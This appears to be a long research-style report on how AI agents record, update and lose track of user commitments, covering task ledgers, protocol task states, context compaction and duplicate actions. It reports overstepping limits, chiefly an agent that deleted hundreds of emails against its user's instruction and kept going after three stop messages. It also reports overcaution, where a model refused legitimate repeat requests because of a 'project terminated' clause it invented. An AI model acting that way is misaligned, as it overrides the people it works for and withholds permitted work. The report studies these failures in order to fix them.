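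An agent can easily mistake a change to part of a commitment for a replacement of the whole. If Ana had written on 4 March "have them delivered to the side door", a new entry made from that message alone would have no quantity or deadline. The new entry should copy every term she didn't change and link each one to the message it came from. Zhao and Wu's edits also preserve unchanged terms, since rescheduling a task doesn't change its action. It is better to record separate jobs as separate entries from the start, even when they come in one request. Otherwise, if Ana asks for chairs and tables and then cancels the tables, the agent has to split the entry.

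For a recurring task, the ledger needs one entry for the arrangement and one for each occasion. Suppose Ana asks for a count of registrations every Monday. With a single entry, the agent would either mark it done after the first Monday and stop, or leave it open and lose track of whether it had sent this week's count. With separate entries, "skip this week" cancels one occasion, while "make it Fridays from now on" supersedes the arrangement and any future occasions the agent has already entered.

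The hardest case is a remark that may or may not change the commitment. If Ana says "sixty might be better", she could be giving an instruction or thinking aloud. The agent should log the remark against C1, leave C1 open and ask her. If the deadline arrives before she answers, ordering 40 is reasonable, because she needs at least that many on either reading and the agent can add 20 later. When the readings conflict, as with "maybe we should do without chairs", the agent should try harder to reach her and mark C1 "on hold" to show the next session that the delay is deliberate. The hold needs its own date for asking her again, so that the request isn't forgotten.

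### Who writes the entries?

Users can record each request explicitly, as they did in The Coordinator. The record is then as accurate as what they enter, but few people would fill in a form every time they ask an assistant for something. The agent can instead infer entries from the conversation, or propose entries for the user to confirm.

Some software infers promises in a very simple way. The code library Agentic looks for phrases such as "I'll check that" in replies where the model used no tools, so that the software can schedule a follow-up. One of its functions extracts only the first such phrase, so it would miss the second promise in "I'll check the price and I'll ask about delivery".

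Tang and colleagues' detector, GPT-6.1 Sol with detailed instructions, reads one turn of a chat and extracts each promise of later action, who is to perform it and what should trigger it. It ignores statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions to the user and pleasantries such as "feel free to ask anytime". Two human annotators labelled 300 replies for comparison.

When the detector found a promise in a reply, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies that contained one. On the harder test of marking the right words, it scored 0.67 out of 1. The misses were fairly harmless in Tang and colleagues' study, which measured how often models make impossible promises, because a miss could only lower that figure. In a ledger, a missed promise would have no entry, so later sessions would have no reason to look for it.

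The detector also tended to find a promise in replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" In Winograd's terms, the agent hasn't accepted the request yet, because the two sides are still settling the conditions. When a scheduler was available, such replies accounted for more than half of the promises that seemed to lack a necessary tool call.

The researchers deliberately chose requests that invite promises, and these figures come from the replies. When they searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for similar requests, they rejected every candidate on review. People had mostly asked those chatbots for text, not for later action. Accuracy could be quite different in an ordinary office thread with several people and half-finished plans.

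An agent also has to detect changes to existing entries, which seems harder. Zhao and Wu tested their store on PM-Bench, the simulated week of deferred tasks. The table compares each model without and with a store. The middle column gives the overall F1 score, and the last gives the share of tasks the model missed after somebody rescheduled, changed or cancelled something.

| Model | Overall score (%) | Missed after a change (%) |
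|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7 → 82.9 | 55.6 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4 → 70.1 | 88.9 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 → 57.2 | 55.6 → 55.6 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2 → 66.2 | 100 → 77.8 |

A structured record helped every model overall. Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone-class device, went from useless to fairly good. But it still missed most of the changed tasks, and Qwen3-8B handled them no better than before. All the percentages in the last column are multiples of one ninth, so there were probably only nine changed tasks. The store also includes steps for checking clocks and outside sources, so the format of the entries can't explain the whole improvement.

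Asking the user to confirm entries would catch many of these errors. When somebody contradicted a fact Khalastchi's robot had stored, it asked for confirmation before updating the record. But if the agent asked about every entry, Ana would soon stop reading the questions. The agent could make ordinary entries without asking and show them in its reply ("I'll order 60 chairs by 10 March, instead of the 40"), so that she can object if it has misunderstood. It could ask for confirmation only when a change would close an entry, such as a cancellation or replacement, because mistakes there are harder for her to notice.

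Ana can confirm what she wants, but the agent needs other evidence of what has happened. If she confirms an entry that lists the chairs as on order, the agent still needs the order number.

### What current systems can record

Two widely used protocols already define statuses for tasks. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data from other software. Both can handle jobs that take minutes or hours.

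*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version of A2A, which its developers froze on 12 March 2026. A task has one of nine states, of which four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. A client (the program that asked for the work) gets an error if it tries to cancel or continue a finished task. In Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "rejected" means that the agent, not the client, turned down the task, either at the start or after later deciding that it can't or won't go on. Winograd's diagram separates these two cases, because the agent backs out of a promise only in the second.

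A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* requires a new task when the client wants a change to finished work, and the new task can refer to the old one. In its example, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then asks for a red one. This resembles superseding, but a reference doesn't show that the old task no longer counts. A hotel booking could refer in the same way to the flight it depends on, and the flight booking would still count. The documentation leaves the client to accept or reject results and track which version is the latest.

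*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that tasks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved into an official extension with the version of 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five statuses, including "completed", which covers calls where the tool ran and returned an error. When a client asks to cancel a task, the server (the program running the tool) must acknowledge the request but may finish the work anyway. The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it makes the request. An agent that did this with an order for 40 chairs might not learn that they had shipped.

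The protocols also differ in what happens when a client loses a task's identifier. A2A 1.0 added a way to list tasks, which Ghumare notes lets a client recover work it would previously have lost. MCP's new version removed its task list, and its specification advises clients to keep identifiers in durable storage. Ana's agent should copy each identifier into its ledger as soon as it gets it. It should copy the result too, because an MCP server may discard a task after a set time.

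The table compares these protocols with three records that agents keep for themselves.

| System | Statuses | Can it record the requester's acceptance? | Release by the requester? | Replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Protocol 1.0 | Submitted, working, input required, authorization required, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, unspecified | No, the client must do so | In part: "canceled" doesn't identify who ended the task | In part: a new task can refer to an old one |
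| Model Context Protocol tasks, July 2026 | Working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled | No | In part: the client can ask, but the server decides | No |
| *MechMath Agent Team* | One status field, which only the coordinator can edit | No field for the requester | No field for the requester | No link between tasks |
| Zhao and Wu's store | Pending, done, canceled | No | In part: "canceled" doesn't identify who cancelled | It overwrites the old action |
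| Wei and colleagues' ledger | Open, released, done, on hold | No | Yes, with the person who caused the change | Only in a free-text note |

None of the five has a status for acceptance or replacement. The nine-status mechanism that Nguyen and colleagues tested comes closer, because the delegating agent has to verify the work and can release the other agent. That mechanism also has no status for replacement.

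This limit is sensible for the protocols, because they describe the progress of one piece of work between two programs, and a commitment may involve several. The agent might ask three suppliers for quotes, place an order and cancel it, all for the same 60 chairs. Ana's ledger should therefore have its own status for the commitment and treat the protocol's reports as events. If the supplier's ordering tool returns "completed" with an error because the bank declined the payment, the agent should log the failed attempt and leave C3 open.

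## What happens to tasks when the agent's history is summarised?

So far, Ana's ledger has been stored outside the model's context. Many agents have no such record and track their tasks only through the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, and the agent may then know about a request only if the summary mentions it.

### How compaction works

The details vary between products, but the steps are similar:

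1. The software starts compaction when the context reaches a set size. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service.
2. A model, usually the one doing the task, writes a summary. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prompts it to cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, what comes next, and any "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
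3. The software builds a new context from the summary. OpenCode adds the agent's general instructions and tells it to continue. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a version that also keeps the latest messages word for word. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.
4. The agent works until the context fills up again. The next summary then covers the previous summary and everything since.

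Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, express the last step as a formula, where S<sub>n</sub> is the nth summary, Δ<sub>n</sub> is the new history since the previous one, and C is the summarizing model:

S<sub>n</sub> = C(S<sub>n−1</sub>, Δ<sub>n</sub>)

The original messages enter this formula only once, when they are new. Suppose Ana had also told her agent on 2 March to show her the price before ordering anything. If the first summary omits this, the second can't restore it. Mistakes carry over in the same way. If the first summary turns Ben's message into "guest list cancelled", later summaries won't show that the cancellation came from Ben, who had no authority to make it.

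Summary prompts tend to focus on getting the agent back to work. The default prompt in an older Anthropic software kit told the model to write the summary "in a way that enables immediate resumption of the task". Developers can write their own prompt, but on Amazon's service it replaces the default, so they have to remember to ask the model to include the user's instructions in the summary.

### Two hundred tasks the agent could already do

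In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent fails after compaction on tasks it can otherwise do. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept 200 tasks that it solved every time: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks.

For each task, the researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The model under test then summarized the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent continued from that point with the summary, and could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. They ran each continuation three times.

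Across twelve summarizing models, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with the worst model's summaries to 68.5% with those of the best, Claude Opus 5. The agent always kept the original request word for word, so losing the request doesn't explain the failures. However, cutting a history to a tenth is severe, and the limit on actions left the agent little room to recover from gaps in the summary. An agent allowed more actions would probably do better.

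Chen and colleagues then looked for six kinds of error in the summaries behind the failed runs. When the summary omitted something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than in other failed runs. It was 13.8 points more likely to do so when the summary did not keep an accurate record of progress. When the summary distorted the goal or a constraint, the agent was 10.5 points more likely to commit to something it hadn't verified.

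These are associations among failed runs, so they don't prove that the summary errors caused the behaviour. A complicated task could be hard to summarise and also lead an agent to repeat itself, and agents sometimes repeat work without any compaction. Still, a causal link is plausible. If a summary left out the 5 March order, Ana's agent could well order another 60 chairs.

### Why coding suffers less than search

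Later compaction made the search tasks harder but the coding tasks easier. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the twelve models where there was a summary. In the last two columns, the agent had neither its history nor a summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary, edited files kept | Coding, no summary, original files |
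|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A coding agent saves its progress in files. Three quarters of the way through, an agent with no memory of its work completed 71.9% of the tasks if it had the edited files, compared with 15.6% if it had to start again from the original files. At the 25% point, adding a summary to the edited files didn't help. A search agent's findings exist mostly in its context, so it can lose more when compaction happens later. Each task appears at only one of the three points, so comparisons between points involve different tasks, but the researchers balanced the groups by length.

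Ana's requests include both kinds. The supplier has a record of her order, which the agent can ask for after compaction. Only the conversation contains her instruction to show her the price first.

### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues forced compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens during long research and programming tasks. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. On one benchmark, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction happened early and frequently.

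But summaries can lose instructions even when the agent's score stays stable. In the ProgramBench benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the model was explicitly prompted to include constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

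The losses accumulate, but more slowly after the first summary, which lost about 31% of the rules. If each later summary had lost 31% of what remained, only about 3% would have been left by the tenth, but about 36% were. Some models seem to restate the rules fairly reliably each time, while others drop them almost at once. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

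Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary still conveyed them. It did for about 81% of them, although a second model used as a judge put the losses at 24.5% instead of 19%. The losses depended heavily on the type of constraint:

- Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build.
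- They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases.
- They dropped 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do, such as leaving a particular file alone.

The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and the model can continue without knowing what it must avoid. Summaries may also omit constraints because they are typically divided into finished work and next steps. An instruction such as "show me the price first" is never finished or the next step, so it doesn't naturally belong under either heading.

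In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these instructions side constraints and use a test suite called ConPact to measure how many of them summaries retain. They inserted 15 constraints into histories of chats, tool use and web research, most of which were about 100,000 tokens long. On average, the summaries retained 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini retained between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. In one setting, models retained about 90% of the constraints from 10,000-token histories, but far fewer from longer ones. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention somewhat, from 24% to 38% for one combination of model and prompt.

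The gap between 81% and 17% probably reflects differences in the material and the models. The users in the real sessions were talking about the work at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly added constraints to the start of unrelated histories and mainly used smaller open-weight models. Even when they used 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, no method retained more than 28.6%, so unnatural wording can't be the whole explanation.

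### Losing track of where the task stands

An agent can also go wrong after compaction even when it can look up every fact again. Min and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent can query without limit. They gave MiniMax-M3 different versions of its history at the point where a run was about to end. The model ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with a summary under the tightest size limit, and 77.2% with only the latest messages.

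Another experiment restarted the agent from 590 compaction points, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often. From the second action onwards, the agent also repeated earlier calls noticeably more often.

The researchers think that a summary turns a sequence of events into a description, making it harder for the agent to tell where it is in the sequence. A summary might list the supplier, the price and the number of chairs without making clear whether the agent was about to order them or had just done so. The experiments don't fully separate this effect from the effects of missing or distorted information, and they mostly concern one model. A ledger entry marked "reported complete", with an order number, would at least make clear whether the agent had already ordered the chairs.

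### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an agent losing one of her instructions in this way. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It then trashed and archived hundreds of emails. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the program.

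Her explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require seeing the summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context when it deleted the emails.

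Wang and colleagues tested the case in a controlled experiment. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, a large simulated inbox and told it not to act without permission. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions, but it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

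The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left the instruction out. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, leaving the summary and mailbox unchanged, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This test is better evidence than the comparison with the period before compaction, because after compaction the agent was only told to continue.

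Repeating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

The software can store constraints separately from the summary, which may lose them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages and copy any constraints into a registry. After the history was summarised, the software added the registry to the end of the summary. The registry retained between 90% and 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. On two-choice questions about what to do next, compliance with the constraints rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

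Asking the summarizing model to pay more attention to constraints worked much less well. In the chat histories, retention stayed below 40%, compared with 90% for the registry. This may be because finding constraints in one message is much easier than keeping them while condensing 100,000 tokens.

A registry also needs a way to remove constraints. Suppose Ana tells her agent not to order chairs until she approves the price, and then approves it. If the registry can only add constraints, the agent may keep waiting and miss the deadline. The rules about who can release a commitment apply to constraints too, since a colleague shouldn't be able to lift Ana's restriction. A constraint could therefore be an ordinary ledger entry with a creditor and a status. It would stay open until the creditor withdraws it or it no longer applies.

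Some simpler measures also have weaknesses. Keeping the original request word for word, as Chen and colleagues did, would preserve Ana's request for 40 chairs but leave her change to 60 in the part that the model summarises. If the summary lost the change, the agent would order 40. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a testing tool that, by default, warns the model to save notes before compaction if the model has somewhere to put them. This helps only if the model recognises what is worth saving, as it must when writing a summary.

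In Salle and colleagues' experiments, saving the entire history to a file and telling the agent where to find it didn't improve task scores. The agent will look in the file only if it suspects that something is missing. However, two of the three models had lost little performance when their history was summarised, and the researchers didn't test whether the file helped agents obey constraints that the summary had left out.

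### Fixed fields for done and open work

*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the free-form summary with a short note that the agent updates at every step. The note is limited to 128 words and punctuation marks and has fields for completed work, remaining obligations and the next operation, plus two technical fields. The software keeps the original observations in an archive, and a small trained model selects the ones that seem relevant to the next action.

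Across three benchmarks and three models, agents using CarryOn completed an average of 75.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% when they kept their full history and 69.0% with the best alternative method. So a shorter context can help an agent if it keeps the right information.

When Li and colleagues removed the note, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on AppWorld fell from 79.8% to 66.1%. Replacing the trained selector with a rule that favoured recent observations lowered it only to 76.2%. Doubling the size of the note didn't help. The team ran each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

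CarryOn's fields cover what an agent needs to finish a single job, but they leave out much of what Ana's agent needs over several weeks. They don't record who asked for something, what the agent mustn't do, or whether a task left the list because the agent finished it or somebody cancelled it. The agent also writes the note itself and may report work as complete when it isn't. If it wrongly lists the chairs as done, the mistake can carry over into the next note, though the original evidence remains in the archive.

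### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

Another approach is to test a summary before the agent uses it. Testing it afterwards is difficult, because an agent that follows a faulty summary will act consistently with it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent continue with its full history while another process writes the summary. A model, by default the one that runs the agent, then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps. If the summary lacks something those steps relied on, or points towards a different plan, the software repairs it before the agent uses it.

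In one example, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. The summary instead described the task as removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, so comparing the two agents' actions would have exposed the error. Most failures were simpler, and about 90% involved only omissions.

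Slipstream improved success in every configuration, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Running the two processes in parallel without the check improved accuracy only slightly, so the check seems to account for the gain. The tests used two fairly small models, with 9 billion and 36 billion parameters, and success rates on the coding tasks remained low, at 41% or less.

Min and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses a similar signal to improve the prompt for writing summaries. It counts the extra blocked or repeated actions that follow each summary, then revises the prompt to favour summaries with fewer. It outperformed existing compression methods on AppWorld, and the revised prompt also worked with a second model.

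Both methods look only a few steps ahead. They could catch the loss of an instruction not to delete emails if the agent is about to go through an inbox. They are much less likely to catch the loss of Ana's request about the guest list, because registration may not close for weeks and nothing the agent does in the meantime depends on the request. For deferred commitments like this, the software can copy every open entry from the ledger into the new context, whether or not the summary mentions it.

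## Why do agents act on tasks that are already closed?

Copying open entries into every new context helps an agent remember its remaining tasks, but the agent may still act on tasks it no longer owes. Ana's agent ordered 60 chairs on 5 March. It might order more because it finds an old note without the later message that changed it, because it can't tell whether the first order went through, or because Ana mentions the chairs and it mistakes this for a new request. It might also carry out a task that nobody has cancelled but that no longer serves any purpose.

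### Memories that outlast their cancellation

A cancellation helps only if the agent sees it. Many agents work from short notes that link to the original records, and looking up every record takes time. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes agents choose to check.

An agent that took over a business had six one-line memories to work from. It could look up the sources of two of them before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut. According to one memory, a targeted discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, but nobody had updated the memory. Looking up the memory's source would bring up both the old record and the new one.

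The six models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up the ban in about 20% of episodes. When the ban was out of date, they still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes (77%). In the 32 episodes where they had looked it up, they followed the newer record every time. When the software used one of the two look-ups on the ban for them, they followed the newer record in 145 of 150 episodes. The models could therefore use the cancellation when they had it, but they rarely looked it up.

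The ban itself seems to have discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory and left the rest, the models looked up that memory in 67% of episodes. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory made no clear difference. A one-sentence instruction to check memories that limit an action the models are considering did work. In a version with three such memories, this instruction corrected almost all of the mistaken decisions.

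The agents in this experiment were too cautious because the ban they were given was outdated, whereas an outdated permission would make an agent do too much. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Suppose Ana lets her agent spend up to $500 without asking, then changes her mind. If the agent retrieves only her first message, it could still spend the money. Nakayashiki's results don't show how often models would check a permission before using it, and the sentence that worked for bans wouldn't direct them to check permissions.

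A message can also make a memory out of date without mentioning it. If Ana moves her event to another hall, the note about delivering to the side door no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such changes, using 400 scenarios. Models struggled to recognise when one change invalidated related memories, and often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions.

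An agent should not delete every outdated memory, because Ana may ask how many chairs she first wanted. The scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026) count it as an error to use an old memory as if it were current, but not to cite it as history. Ana's ledger keeps C1, the request for 40 chairs, marked as superseded, so the agent can still cite it.

### Retrying an action that may have worked

Suppose the agent sends the order for 60 chairs and then crashes, or the supplier's website stops responding. The chairs may or may not be on order.

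After a crash, the software around the model may repeat an action before the model has decided anything. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested, without a language model, five frameworks that save an agent's progress so that it can resume later. After Khan killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, although its documentation said it would resume "without re-running completed work". Developers who use LlamaIndex Workflows are instead told to make earlier steps safe to repeat. When several processes resumed a run that was waiting for a person's answer, they usually all carried out the action, so a single approval from Ana could produce several orders. The tests show that the fault exists but did not measure how often it occurs in practice.

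Repeating work is even riskier when the agent uses a language model. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that re-running a failed task produces a different output each time, while its tool calls may repeat effects in the outside world. On its second attempt, the agent might order from a different supplier, and neither supplier would recognise the duplicate.

The identifier an agent sends with an order gives better protection if the supplier treats it as an idempotency key. If the supplier receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of taking a second order. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how much such keys help when a service fails to confirm an action. Li gave the agents simulated services for billing, email and similar jobs, and instructed them to make every action happen exactly once.

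When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost never repeated the action (0.5% of episodes), because they checked before trying again. But if the request was still on its way, they found nothing when they checked, and they created duplicates in 56% of episodes. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of episodes. No error appeared, so the agent had no reason to check.

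Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time T when its first request never arrives, and the service's records lag by time λ. Now suppose the first request does arrive, but after more than T + λ. Until then, both cases look the same to the agent, so if it resends the request in the first case, it also resends it in the second, and the action happens twice. Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish it.

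When Li let the agents attach a key to every action, they almost always did, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request produced a duplicate. Without keys, agents did better on actions they couldn't check than on those they could, because when they couldn't check, they usually asked a person what had happened.

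An agent can also repeat completed steps while recovering from an error. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code to operate the simulated apps in AppWorld. A block of code might add an item to a cart, save an address and then fail. The agent then rewrites the block and runs it again. In 30 of the 143 cases they could assess, the recovery did harm, and in 20 of these it duplicated something. In the others, the agent deleted a user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the models were old, so the rate may not apply to current ones.

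Keys help only if the agent reuses the same key when it repeats an operation. In a small trial with gpt-oss-20b, Trofimov and Novikov provided a tool that blocked repeated keys, but the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code, and harm did not fall. Li's agents rarely changed their keys, perhaps because they were stronger models or because they were repeating a single call rather than rewriting a program.

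Software could instead derive the key from the request's contents. In Trofimov and Novikov's cases, this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched required actions to earlier ones, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time window to the key, so two identical orders on different days count as separate, but a retry in the next window would also get a new key. An identifier from the ledger, such as C3, avoids both problems as long as the software issues a new one only when Ana agrees to a second order.

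### When a task has lost its purpose

Khalastchi's office robot announced a visitor who was already standing next to the host. Nobody had cancelled the announcement, and the robot had no rule that treated the two men's meeting as evidence that the host already knew. It also made no final check before speaking.

Khalastchi compares this to a familiar software fault, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. His advice is to "decide late enough, and remember why". A modern vision model could probably see that the two were talking, but this would help only if the software ran it just before the announcement and used the result to decide what to do.

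The robot's software sometimes dropped tasks after a set time. A time limit may remove slow tasks that the agent still owes along with pointless ones. Suppose Ana asks for a reminder to book a photographer and then books one herself. Her agent should look for a booking when the reminder is due rather than delete the reminder after a week. If it finds one, it can tell her that it is closing the reminder and why, so that she can object. For a purchase, it would be safer to ask first.

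### When a second mention looks like a second order

In all these cases, the agent lacks some information. But *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) found that an agent may repeat a finished task even when it is given an accurate list that shows the task as done.

In one study, agents worked on simulated procurement projects of 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed some of the prerequisites. Each episode had one session and one cooperative user, so the study doesn't test whether an agent can keep track across sessions or tell who has the right to cancel.

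Zhang and colleagues describe the project as a task-state machine, G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps.
- E lists which steps require which others.
- σ gives each step a status: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly asked the agent to repeat.

A step is done only if there is a receipt for it, and blocked if it depends on another step that isn't done. When the user asks for a step, the agent should carry it out once if it is ready or if the user has authorised a repeat. Otherwise, it should confirm that a completed step is done, name what a blocked step is missing, or decline a step the user cancelled. An agent can go wrong in six ways.

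| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without authorisation |
| Superseded execution | Carries out a step that the user cancelled |
| Premature execution | Carries out a blocked step |
| Omission | Fails to carry out a step that is ready |
| Unrequested execution | Carries out a different step from the one requested |
| Refused redo | Refuses to repeat a step when the user has authorised it |

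To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line with the step's code and the work-order number from the user's message. Software checked these lines by exact matching, so no model judged the results.

### The trap turn

In one ten-step project, the user asked for the insurance certificate on turn 15, and the agent obtained it under work order W1941. On turn 20, the user told the agent to sort out the delivery insurance paperwork and gave a new number, W7375, but didn't ask for a second certificate. The correct response was to confirm that the job was done.

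The agent mistook a new work-order number for a new order, although the project brief included instructions to perform each step once and repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly ordered it. Without those instructions, a careful person might have made the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same project with the task state presented in four ways:

- **Transcript only.** The agent saw the brief and the conversation, and obtained the certificate again.
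- **Accurate checklist.** The software added the correct status of every step to each message. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and obtained the certificate again.
- **Direct instruction.** The software worked out which step the message was about and added a line saying that the step was done and the agent should not redo it. The agent confirmed that the job was complete.
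- **Enforcement gate.** The agent received the same instruction, and the software would also have refused an invalid action. The agent cited the old work order, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent made no errors at all, with 128 episodes in each cell.

| Model and project | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
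| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38 | 55 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50 | 59 | 87 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80 | 80 | 88 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63 | 88 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25 | 32 | 68 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32 | 36 | 75 | 97 |

We can learn little about the models from their high scores with the gate. An agent that tried to carry out every request would score 99% with the same gate, because the software would refuse the invalid ones.

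The main results also understate how useful the checklist is. Agents sometimes declined a request but quoted the code and work-order number while doing so, and the scoring counted this as carrying out the step. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting these replies as failures, Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects rose from 55% to 79% with the checklist and from 38% to 50% with the transcript. The instruction (90%) and the gate (98%) still scored higher.

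The order was similar when the agent called actual tools, with Qwen3-235B scoring 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%. In a second set of projects about releasing software, the checklist was no better than the transcript.

### What reasoning changes

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, the gap between the transcript and the gate on ten-step projects fell from 60 percentage points to 15, and no difference between neighbouring methods was statistically clear. On 15-step projects, the checklist still clearly beat the transcript, but the gate was no better than the instruction.

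This improvement depended on the sentence in the brief about performing each step once. Without it, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 29% on ten-step projects with the transcript alone, though some of that difference may come from changes to the order of the requests. A cleaner comparison tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, on the same schedule with and without the sentence. Adding it raised the score from 16 to 32 out of 32 with reasoning, but only from 4 to 11 without reasoning. For a strong reasoning model, adding this one sentence to the brief may provide much of the gate's benefit.

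Reasoning also introduced new errors. Qwen3-235B sometimes refused a step that was ready because of a "project terminated" clause it had invented. On five-step projects with the checklist, it refused 23 legitimate requests to repeat a step.

### Why the checklist didn't stop the agent

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 trap turns with Qwen3-235B without reasoning, changing one thing at a time.

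| Change at the trap turn | Replies that repeated the finished step (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10 |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21 |
| Instruction not to redo the step, in the user's message | 1 |
| The same instruction, in the system prompt | 9 |
| Agent's own earlier booking line rewritten as prose | 36 |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79 |

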